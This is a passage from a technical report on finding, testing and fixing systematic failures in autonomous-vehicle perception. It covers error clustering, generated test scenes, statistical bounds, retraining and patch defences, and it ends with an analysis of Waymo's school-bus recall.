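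2. **Cluster.** An algorithm finds dense groups among the errors and sets isolated errors aside. The program then adds correct detections that lie close to each group.
3. **Describe.** One model answers questions about the image regions, a second asks follow-up questions for up to ten rounds, and the second model then summarises the likely causes in a sentence or two.
4. **Test.** An engineer types a description, and the program retrieves matching images and calculates how well the detector does on them.

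In one example, a car detector reported a car where there were three barrels. A wider crop of the image showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the error.

Adding the correct detections is essential because the number of misses alone doesn't give the error rate. If a cluster contains 40 missed cars and the detector found 400 similar ones, it missed about 9% of such cars. If it found only ten, it missed 80%. The fourth step also needs images that weren't used to form the cluster, since a group assembled from errors has a high error rate by construction.

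Two earlier methods introduced parts of this procedure. Domino (2022) used embeddings to find groups of errors and filled in sentence templates to describe them. AdaVision (2023) let a person describe a suspected weakness in words, retrieved matching images and repeated the process. Yan and colleagues consider methods such as Domino poorly suited to detectors, because an embedding of a whole street scene doesn't separate a missed cyclist from the cars that the detector found in the same image.

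Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order and start with the descriptions. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model helps to generate others from a sample of the images. The vision-language model then checks every object against every description. Its answer isn't a plain yes or no but a score:

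c = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw values the model gives to the two answers before it chooses one. If they are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises. This assumes that a real trigger causes more errors the more clearly it is present.

To test the method, the researchers ran four detectors on about 12,000 images, and three experts defined 21 kinds of detection error. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions and to a similar set for segmentation. For detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 on Precision@10, the share of its ten top-ranked results that are correct, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods.

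That is a clear improvement, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would find triggers in a fleet's recordings. Only 3,769 of the images come from driving data, and the rest show everyday scenes and faces. The researchers also replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined groups. This gives a clean comparison between methods, but it removes the scattered, unrelated errors that make real groups hard to find.

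### False alarms from many comparisons

A program that checks thousands of subgroup descriptions will find some high error rates by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 harmless subgroups and flags any whose error rate would be that high by chance only 1% of the time. It will flag about ten of them, and if the tests are independent, the chance that it flags none is about 1 in 23,000.

Suppose there are also five real triggers. The detector misses 10% of objects in each harmless subgroup and 30% in each triggered one. The program has 50 independent images of each subgroup and flags a subgroup if it has 11 or more misses, which happens in 0.94% of harmless subgroups.

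| Procedure | Harmless subgroups flagged | Real triggers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 11 or more misses | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| The same test repeated on 50 fresh images | 0.09 | 4.2 |
| One test, 17 or more misses | 0.004 | 1.6 |

After the first test, two thirds of the flagged subgroups are harmless, although each of these has a measured miss rate of at least 22%, more than twice its true rate. An engineer looking through their images may well find a plausible explanation for the high measured rates. A second test on fresh images removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps most of the real triggers. A stricter limit on a single test also removes the false alarms but loses about two thirds of the real triggers.

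GH-ESD also has this problem, even though it looks for a trend. In its standard form, it sorts objects by score, measures the trend in many overlapping windows and uses the steepest one. A few misses that fall by chance at one end of a small window can produce a steep trend, and this happens more often as the method checks more windows. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that requires a strong correlation with a p-value below 0.05, but across 1,000 descriptions that threshold could still allow dozens of false alarms.

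Fresh images have to show different encounters, because 50 frames of one parked car, recorded over five seconds, are closer to one observation than to 50. The second test can require a lot of data when the subgroup is rare. If one image in 10,000 belongs to the subgroup, a developer needs about 500,000 new images to expect 50 examples, and a person or a program has to find them.

### Combinations nobody recorded

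Recorded data can't show how a detector handles a combination that no car has recorded, or that the combination is too rare to matter. If a combination appears in none of 100,000 independent drives, its true frequency could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000 drives at 95% confidence. A service with half a million trips a week, about as many as Waymo has reported, could then encounter it about 15 times a week.

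A dataset that is sufficient for one city doesn't stay sufficient, because the places a car drives in and its software both change. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 therefore added a clause on monitoring cars after release. Engineers can catch some effects of these changes by running the new software on old recordings, but to test an unrecorded combination of conditions before a customer's car encounters it, they have to stage or generate the scene.

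## Generating test scenes and searching them for failures

Developers can test a detector on scenes their fleet has never recorded, such as a pink coupe in a stormy city. They can render the scene in a 3D simulator, create it with an image generator, or edit a real recording to include it. They can also drive a pink coupe onto a test track. These methods differ in how precisely engineers can control the scene, how closely the result resembles real sensor data, and how much each test costs.

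### Simulators, generators, recordings and tracks

A 3D simulator calculates what a sensor would record from models of objects, surfaces and light. Engineers can change one thing in a scene and keep everything else identical, and they know where every object is without labelling it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for the widely used simulator CARLA, pairs familiar routes with altered ones to measure how much worse a model drives after the change. Its tests of seven driving models showed that they still relied on regularities of the simulator and its data. The benchmark scores driving rather than detection, so a failed route doesn't show whether perception was at fault.

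Simulated sensor data can also differ from real data in objects' appearance, the sensor's characteristics and the complexity of the background, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested the gap between simulated and real data for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated data did poorly on real data, and adding even a little real data to the training made them much better. This is evidence of a gap for one unusual sensor, but it doesn't show how many failures found in CARLA would not occur on a real road.

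Image generators need no hand-built 3D models, but the SCROD experiments showed that they can get an angle wrong or add flaws that affect only some detectors. An edited recording keeps the real sensor data except where the program changes it. Engineers can also reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and let the car take a different path through it. But the recording has no views from places the original car never passed, and Waymo (2026) reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the new route differs too much from the old one.

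| Source of scenes | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D simulator | Exact | Limited by the models of surfaces and sensors | High to build, low per test |
| Image generator | Good only for attributes the generator follows | Resembles photographs, may contain hidden flaws | About 50 seconds of computing per picture with SCROD |
| Edited recording | Limited to what the edit can change | High outside the edited area | About a second per image for simple edits |
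| Track test | A few features at a time | Real car and sensors, but dummies instead of people | Minutes per run, plus a track, a car and staff |

A simulator that is easier than reality can make engineers overconfident, and one with unrealistic flaws can produce false alarms that lead them to repair something that works (*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026). *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure software tests, two mixtures of real and simulated testing, and fully real tests. It used a small vehicle with a camera and lidar on indoor courses, and identified conditions in which a failure in one kind of test did not occur in another. The results don't show how large the gap between simulation and reality is for a full-size car, but they are a good reason to reproduce a simulated failure with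 real sensors before redesigning a detector.

### BEV2EGO and the Mean Median Score

SCROD could place only one car in the centre of a picture. BEV2EGO, its successor, starts from an overhead plan, known as a bird's-eye view, and turns it into the view from a car:

1. The program draws a crossroads from above and places two cars on it.
2. It projects the plan into a camera image, where a car twice as far away appears half as tall.
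3. It works out which side of each car the camera sees. This depends on position as well as rotation. A car turned by 45 degrees in the middle of the road can show the camera a different side when it moves to the right.
4. SCROD's models draw each car from that angle, and a generator paints the surroundings around a mask that marks the road.

Without the mask, generators sometimes put cars on trees or in the sea. The researchers trained the part that follows the mask on about 5,400 driving images. They used 120 scenes to compare four ways of painting the background. The method they chose was the best at preserving the cars' outlines and producing the requested road and cars.

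For the 1,200 two-car scenes, with nine seeds each, the program kept the cars close together and roughly parallel, so one often hid part of the other.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* calls the error score behind the earlier colour comparison the Mean Median Score (MMS):

MMS = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ [1 − medianⱼ(cᵢⱼ)]

Here cᵢⱼ is the detector's highest "car" confidence in picture j, counting only boxes whose IoU with the true box reaches threshold i. The median is over the nine pictures of a scene, and the sum is over n thresholds. The published scores are the result multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

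Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 in four of the nine pictures and 0.1 in the other five. The median is 0.1, so the score is 90. If the detector recognises the car in one more picture, the median rises to 0.9 and the score drops to 10. A score based on the average would only fall from 54 to 46. The median ignores errors in a minority of the pictures, so it suits a search for errors that persist from seed to seed.

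The table compares scores over all 1,200 scenes with standard accuracy, which is mean average precision on COCO's ordinary photographs.

| Detector | Standard accuracy (higher is better) | MMS at IoU 0.5 | MMS averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterRCNN2 | 46.7 | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |

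YOLOv5x6 has the highest standard accuracy but a much worse MMS than FasterRCNN2. The researchers conclude that developers should test detectors on their weakest subgroups and not rely on average accuracy. That is good advice, but the difference in MMS is weak evidence that YOLOv5x6 misses more cars. A detector that gives every car a confidence of 0.7 has an MMS of 30, even if it detects them all at a threshold of 0.5. Uniformly lower confidence wouldn't reduce standard accuracy, which depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. The three large YOLO models in the study all had an MMS between 31 and 34, which is consistent with YOLO models giving lower confidence values. MMS also doesn't penalize a detector for reporting cars where there are none.

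The earlier SCROD experiments, which counted wrong labels, ranked these two detectors in the opposite order. The scenes and the scoring both differed, so neither result shows which detector is safer in rare scenes.

BEV2EGO is more convincing when changing one feature of a scene sharply changes a detector's output. In one scene, YOLOv5n's confidence in a partly hidden blue car fell from 32% to zero when the car in front covered slightly more of it. FasterRCNN2 mistook a black sports car behind a green SUV for a boat until the researchers changed the car's colour or uncovered more of it.

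### Checking the pictures against real ones

The researchers used real images to check only the effect of one car hiding another. Testing all their findings would have required photographs of the same cars in the same colours, positions and surroundings, and no such dataset exists. They made 600 images by cutting cars out of real photographs and sliding one in front of another, using six backgrounds. They then compared the detectors' scores on these images with their scores on generated cars seen from within ten degrees of a side view.

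For five detectors, the average rank correlation between the two sets was 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers averaged over different degrees of occlusion, so the correlation apparently compares how the detectors rank at each degree. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five gives 0.9, so the detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. With all ten detectors, the correlation fell to 0.66.

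Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show that the error rates on generated and real images match. A detector could hold the same rank on both sets while missing 40% of the generated cars and 4% of the real ones. The check also used composites as its "real" images and didn't cover colour. If a detector fails on a generated brown coupe, the failure therefore still needs to be confirmed with photographs of a real one.

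### Why random testing isn't enough

Suppose an engineer wants to test 10 colours, 5 body types, 36 angles, 5 sizes and 20 backgrounds. That makes

10 × 5 × 36 × 5 × 20 = 180,000 scenes

At nine pictures per scene and SCROD's 50 seconds per picture, one A100 chip would take about two and a half years to generate the pictures for all 180,000 scenes. Adding a second car with its own colour and body type would raise the number of scenes to nine million. If the detector fails in only 20 of the original 180,000 scenes, an engineer who picks scenes at random would need to test about 27,000 for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

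Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next test. It needs a score that shows how close a detector came to failing, because a pass or fail result gives the search no direction. MMS can serve as this score.

Bayesian optimisation works as follows:

1. Test a few scenes and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested scene and how uncertain each prediction is.
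3. Test the scene that looks most promising, add the result to the data, and repeat.

One rule for the third step is to choose the scene with the greatest probability of exceeding the worst score found so far. Suppose that score is 60. The model predicts 55 for scene A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 45 for scene B, with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are normally distributed, A has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 60 and B has a 23% chance. The program tests B, although its predicted score is lower, because that prediction is less certain.

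*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) provides a way to check whether such a search finds several separate groups of failures or stays near one. The study simulated all 1,331 combinations of three variables with 11 values each, so the researchers knew in advance which combinations made a car leave the road. They were testing a driving controller, whose errors may change more smoothly than a detector's. FCOS's label for the purple coupe switched from "car" to "suitcase" within ten degrees, and a model that assumes gradual change could easily miss such a jump.

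Evolutionary search can handle attributes that have no natural order, such as colour. Lu and colleagues describe a common form in which each scenario is a list of variables, such as a vehicle's speed and the density of fog. The program keeps the scenes with the worst scores, combines their attributes and makes random changes. Combining a pink coupe on a highway with an orange SUV on a snowy street might produce a pink SUV on a snowy street. However, the scenes it keeps can end up being variations of one trigger, while other triggers remain undiscovered.

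Adaptive stress testing searches for a sequence of disturbances that causes a failure, rather than a single scene. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies it to perception. Its program adds a disturbance drawn from a statistical model to each frame of recorded sensor data and feeds the result to the perception system, until the tracker loses an object or predicts the wrong path. Monte Carlo tree search tries many possible sequences and spends more time on those that seem likely to end in failure.

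The method favours more probable failures. Suppose each frame has an independent 10% chance of losing some lidar points, and five such frames in a row make the tracker lose a car. That sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If a single extreme disturbance has the same effect but a probability of 1 in 100 million, engineers should usually deal with the missing lidar points first.

A search that seeks out failures can't estimate how common they are just by counting them. Importance sampling can correct for this if the engineers know how much more often they chose each scene than it would occur naturally. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 scenes, but the engineers include it in half of 1,000 tests. Each of those tests then gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 400 of the 500 triggered tests fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is

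400 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) combined this technique with a model of a camera detector's errors. The program learned which errors to sample more often as a simulated braking situation developed. The paper reports accurate failure probabilities from a feasible number of simulations. These estimates still depend on the error model, so they exclude any trigger missing from it.

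### Checking answers without knowing them

A search also needs a way to recognise a failure. When a program generates a scene, it records each car's position, so engineers can compare the detector's output with those positions. For edited recordings, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the detector's output changes as it should when they alter the input.

Lu and colleagues' study of traffic lights uses two such rules, where m is the detector, i the image and τ the change:

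weather and camera effects: m(τ(i)) = m(i)

changes to the traffic lights: m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i))

Under the first rule, adding rain to a picture of a red light shouldn't change the detector's output. Under the second, if the program turns the light green, the output should change from "stop" to "go" at the same place. The researchers applied 12 changes to two public datasets totalling about 46,600 images, and each new image took 0.88 seconds to generate. The altered images made detectors miss lights, confuse their colours and mistake a car's rear lights for traffic lights.

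The table gives the average fall in mean average precision for four of the changes, and the share of altered images from the larger dataset that human reviewers judged unnatural.

| Change | Fall in score | Unnatural images |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the traffic light | 63.9% | 32% to 56% |
| Motion blur | 63.5% | Under 10% |
| Fog | 50.3% | 32% to 56% |
| Shrinking the scene | 17.1% | Under 10% |

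Metamorphic testing works only if the change is harmless. Many of the unnatural fog and snow images hid the traffic light from people too. Under the first rule, missing such a light counts as a failure even though no detector could have found it, so part of the drop in scores for fog doesn't represent a fault. When the researchers removed the unnatural images, the detectors' scores dropped less. The result for motion blur is more reliable because reviewers accepted more than nine in ten of those images. However, the blur filter was 15 pixels wide, so it may have smeared small, distant lights more than a real camera would.

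In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) gradually increase the strength of fog, rain and other effects added to images. For each image, they record the lowest strength at which the detector's output differs from its output on the original. Across 100 images and seven effects, this averaged 71.9% of full strength for Faster R-CNN and about 43% for the YOLO models. These percentages are settings in an image-editing library, so they don't convert directly into metres of visibility.

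The search could be faster if a detector that fails in light fog always failed in heavier fog too. With 100 fog levels, repeatedly halving the range would then find the limit in about seven tests instead of as many as 100. Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether detectors behave this way, so they try the levels in order.

Comparing outputs can work on unlabelled recordings. But if a detector misses a yellow car in sunshine and again when rain is added, the outputs agree and the test passes. To expose that error, an engineer has to change the feature that causes it, for example by recolouring the car.

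### Generative driving simulators

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used world models, which generate the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions. These models allow closed-loop tests, in which braking or steering changes what the car sees next. *Drive&Gen* (2025) evaluates driving models and generated video together, and notes that concerns remain about how realistic synthetic sensor data is.

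Waymo's version generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it with text, a road layout or driving commands. The examples Waymo published in February 2026 include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded residential street. About two months later, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. Waymo hasn't said which floods it had simulated or how its software responded, so the incident doesn't show that the simulator was wrong. But even with a simulator that can generate floods, engineers may not test the combination of depth, road and speed that causes a failure. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how well simulated failures match real ones.

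Xiaomi also feeds generated camera views into its own driving software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports how closely its videos resemble real ones on the nuScenes dataset, but this doesn't establish that a detector would make the same errors on both. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that generated images should match those from the production cameras in number, calibration, resolution and pixel statistics, because a mismatch can itself cause perception errors.

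In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) instructed two open world models, Vista and Epona, to generate videos of a car performing eight kinds of manoeuvre in 400 driving scenes. They then used another model to identify what the car did in each video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
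| Commanded manoeuvre performed | 33% | 54% |
| Time for which the average path error stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Both performed the correct manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, though even Epona performed the wrong one almost half the time. Both were poor at starting and stopping. If a planner brakes for a pedestrian and the generated car keeps moving, the test records a collision that the planner didn't cause.

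Two models are too few to show how realism and control are related in general, and company simulators may do better. Oefinger and colleagues propose counting a generative simulator's results as safety evidence only within declared conditions, and only after its developers have shown that success in simulation predicts success in reality. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes a more limited comparison, running the same driving model in a generative simulator and in one based on reconstructed recordings while keeping the rest of the test unchanged. This can isolate the simulator's influence on driving, but agreement between two simulators doesn't prove that either matches real driving conditions.

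### What a test without failures shows

If a detector fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n for large n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
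| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that a detector fails in fewer than about 1% of scenes drawn the same way. They provide almost no evidence about a trigger that appears in one scene in 10,000, because 300 random scenes have only a 3% chance of including it. To get the same 1% bound for scenes with that trigger, an engineer needs 300 trials that all contain it and produce no failures.

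The trials also have to be independent. If 297 pictures show 33 scenes with nine seeds each, it is safest to count them as 33 trials, which gives a bound of about 9%. The formula doesn't apply to a guided search that finds no failures, because the search uses earlier results to choose each new scene. If a generator made the scenes, the bound applies to the detector's failure rate on that generator's pictures, not on the road.

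### Varying clothing and colour on the track

A track test avoids most doubts about realism, but it can include only a few people, cars and outfits. Standard tests have not varied clothing enough. The Honda, for example, did well in IIHS's standard night tests but didn't slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips when its low beams were on.

Running 300 trials for every outfit isn't practical. In the car-park tests of altered road signs, each slow run took about three minutes. At that pace, 300 runs would take about 15 hours, and testing ten outfits would take about 150 hours for each model of car.

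Finding a systematic error takes far fewer runs than proving a low failure rate. If a car fails to respond to an outfit 95% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of revealing it. A tester with time for 30 runs will usually find more triggers by trying 30 outfits once each than by trying one outfit 30 times. The tester can then repeat the runs that failed.

The same applies to target cars, because the colour that was hardest to detect in the BEV2EGO scenes differed from one body type to another. A track test with one car in one colour therefore can't represent the rest. Engineers could use generated scenes to find the colours and angles that seem most likely to make each detector fail, then test those with real cars. Testing organisations that can't inspect a manufacturer's detector could choose colours and clothes at random and keep them secret until the test, so that manufacturers can't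 design for one familiar dummy.

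## Removing a known trigger and checking that it is gone

Once a test has shown that a detector misses, say, orange SUVs on snowy streets, the developer can retrain the detector or filter the image before the detector receives it. The developer can also add a sensor or a consistency check to catch the error afterwards, or restrict the car's operation to avoid the trigger. The right choice depends on where the error arises. For example, retraining can't recover a laser pulse that black paint has absorbed, but infrared-reflective paint can reflect the pulse instead.

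### Training on the failing cases

The most direct remedy is to add correctly labelled pictures of the trigger and continue training. This can work if the sensor data contains enough information to recognise the object, as it did for the pink coupe that FasterRCNN2 identified every time. But 100 new pictures among 100,000 old ones make up 0.1% of the training data. If the developer shows the model each new picture 50 times as often as each old one, their share rises to 4.8%.

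This extra weight can make the network worse at detecting other objects, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. A change that raises the score for orange SUVs may lower it for something else. Researchers call this loss of an earlier ability forgetting. Mixing old pictures into the new training reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

Removing a trigger can add more misses than it prevents, even if the miss rate elsewhere rises only slightly. Suppose the trigger appears in one encounter in 10,000, and retraining cuts its miss rate from 95% to 5% but raises the rate for everything else from 1% to 1.02%. In a million encounters, retraining removes 90 misses and adds 200. This may still be worthwhile if the new misses are scattered, because a tracker can fill the gaps, but if they share a feature, retraining has created a new trigger.

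In February 2026, Pettersen and Zhu reported how repeated retraining affected a detector that finds cones along a racetrack. A student racing team at Oxford Brookes University had developed it for a driverless car. The baseline version had no training on bad weather. The team trained the next version on synthetic images of seven weather and lighting conditions and on extra pictures of orange cones, which were scarce in the original data. It then built two more versions, one with more synthetic images and one with real images of adverse conditions.

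Pettersen and Zhu ran their test of gradually stronger weather effects on 100 real track images. The table gives the average strength at which the detector's output first changed, so a higher number is better.

| Condition | Baseline | Retrained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 83.9% | 89.6% after the first round, then slightly lower |
| Sun flare | 65% | 92.5% after the first round |
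| Brightness | 86.7% | 100% in every version |
| Snow | 72.4% | 69.7% in the best version |

Performance in rain and darkness improved by only two to five percentage points, and results in fog showed no clear pattern. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that such training can help but brings diminishing returns, and that the models may also have lost some of what they had learned.

The gain for sun flare is large enough to be convincing, but the evidence for forgetting is weaker. In the study's other experiment, one model's results for fog had a standard deviation of 25 points across images. If the spread is similar here, an average over 100 images would be uncertain by about 2.5 points, nearly as much as the drop for snow. The snow filter was also unrealistic, since every detector in that experiment lost confidence abruptly at the weakest setting and then partly recovered. The test also compares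 a detector's output with its own output on the clear image, so a cone that it mislabels the same way in both images counts as unchanged.

Retraining is less dependable against an attacker, who can search for a new pattern after each repair. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* tested this on models that estimate depth from two cameras. After further training on known patterns, the models resisted those patterns well, but a new search against the retrained models found patterns that still caused substantial errors.

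### Filters and certificates against patches

A filter blurs or compresses the image, or covers areas that look like a patch, before the image reaches the detector. The detector doesn't need retraining, but blurring also removes detail from small, distant objects. An attacker who knows the filter can treat it as one more transformation, like a change of distance or light, and optimise the patch to work despite it. A filter's success against existing patches is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

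A certificate is a proof that no patch within stated limits can change a particular result. One way to obtain it for a sign works as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of the image and covers a different square in each. It spaces the squares so that any patch up to a chosen size lies completely under at least one of them.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and accepts the sign if the detector finds it in any copy.
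3. In testing, engineers check that the detector finds the unaltered sign in every copy.

If the third step succeeds, no single patch of that size can hide the sign in that image. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one of the squares covers it, so the copy with that square is identical to the corresponding copy of the unaltered image.

The proof can require a lot of computing. In the example camera from earlier sections, a sign 75 centimetres wide is 62 pixels across at 20 metres, and a 30-centimetre patch is 25. If the covering squares are 40 pixels wide, they can be at most 16 pixels apart. The developer then needs 7,854 copies of an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Larger squares would reduce the number, but a square 62 pixels wide could hide the whole sign. The developer could cover only the areas around likely signs, but would then have to prove that a patch can't affect the choice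 of areas.

This certificate doesn't cover a larger patch, two separate patches, or a poster that imitates a sign. Accepting a sign detected in any copy makes the poster attack easier and can increase unnecessary braking. The certificate also doesn't help with a yellow sports car that the detector misses even without a patch. A certified rate of 60% means that the proof succeeded for 60% of the test images, not that 60% of attacks fail, and the rate may be lower on another city's streets.

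### Extra sensors and consistency checks

Adding a different kind of sensor helps with triggers that affect only one kind, but the software then has to resolve disagreements between sensors. If a camera and a lidar wrongly disagree about an obstacle in 0.1% of frames, they do so 36 times an hour at ten frames a second. Braking only after five disagreements in a row keeps the car from braking for isolated errors, but delays braking by about half a second, or seven metres at 50 km/h.

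For stereo cameras, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* suggests using lidar's direct measurements to correct the estimated depth, but does not test this. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' evaluation of the stripe attack included a model that combines stereo and lidar, so developers should test such a combination before relying on it.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depth while the cameras are running. Suppressing a doubtful distance estimate doesn't supply the true distance, so the planner must either get a measurement from another sensor or treat the object as close and slow the car.

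The evenly spaced bars of an ordinary fence could also set off the defence and cause unnecessary braking. To judge the defence, a developer would need to know what share of attacks it catches and how often it suppresses correct distances on ordinary streets.

Comparing successive frames can also expose false depth, but some comparisons miss it. Suppose stripes triple the estimated distance to a stationary car, so that it seems 30 metres away when it is 10, and the camera car approaches at 5 metres per second. The false distance shrinks at 15 metres per second. The true and false figures both give two seconds until impact, so checking them against how fast the car grows in the image would not reveal the error. Radar would reveal it, because it measures speed directly and would give 5 metres per second.

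### Keeping the car away from a trigger

A developer can also change where and when the car drives. This works for triggers the operator can predict from a map, a clock or a weather forecast, such as roadworks or floods, but not for a pink coupe that could appear anywhere. The change is quick because the developer doesn't have to find the cause first. According to NHTSA's record of the construction-zone recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. Waymo also made operational changes on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars drove into a flood in San Antonio.

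Suspending driving when a trigger is likely to occur reduces service. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils travelled to and from school. If that meant four hours on each of 180 school days, it would remove about 8% of the hours in a year, and probably a larger share of trips because many people travel at those times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts.

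Some restrictions depend on the perception system they are meant to protect. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system that allows hands-off driving only on divided highways with clear lane markings. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the system can't steer safely. They recommend cautious activation rules and checks with different kinds of sensors. A cautious rule will sometimes block hands-off driving on a suitable road, but this is less dangerous than allowing it on an unsuitable one.

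### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a repair can address one cause of a dangerous behaviour and leave others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that changes how its cars predict other road users' behaviour |
| 22 September 2025 | First known event that Waymo later attributes to this change |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
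| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall for the software on 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the fix worked |

The investigation began with a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September, a driverless car came out of a side street and stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The car then drove around the front of the bus and past children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

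Waymo attributed the original fault to prediction and the driving rules, not to detection. According to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, the affected cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. That rule had caused no such problem until the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus and drove on to clear the road.

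The fix stopped the cars from putting this rule ahead of staying still for a bus with active signals. Waymo says it validated the change before release and that the fault caused no collisions. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025.

In a letter to Waymo, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and in one of these a student was still in the road. Installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, and the five passes don't prove that the fix failed. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) followed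 on 3 December.

The incidents continued after every car had the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January. Assistant Chief Pickford, a district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket has no effect on how a fleet drives unless engineers change the software.

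One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

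The November fix couldn't have prevented this, because the car didn't move off to make way for the bus. It had asked a person to judge the signals, and the person answered wrongly. The question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active, although Waymo may have designed its cars to ask for confirmation even after detecting active signals. Waymo was also working on recognition. It had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the district, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

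The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times. By 13 November, NHTSA had published no finding on whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

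The fix may have substantially reduced the weekly rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 36 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout both periods, most would fall in the second unless the weekly rate had dropped by more than three quarters.

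Waymo's own statement makes the November fix look weaker. If the incidents also stopped at the end of March, the majority must have happened in about 15 school weeks, and the weekly rate that winter was at least 60% of the earlier rate. A larger fleet and closer attention from schools could explain part of this, and incidents can occur without being cited. But if both statements are true, most of the improvement probably came from something Waymo changed after November.

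### How to check a repair

To check that a trigger is gone, the developer needs new examples of it, because a model can learn the particular pictures used for retraining. About 300 independent encounters without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The developer also needs new scenes for each attempt. A detector that still misses 1% of triggered encounters has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. If the developer tries five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

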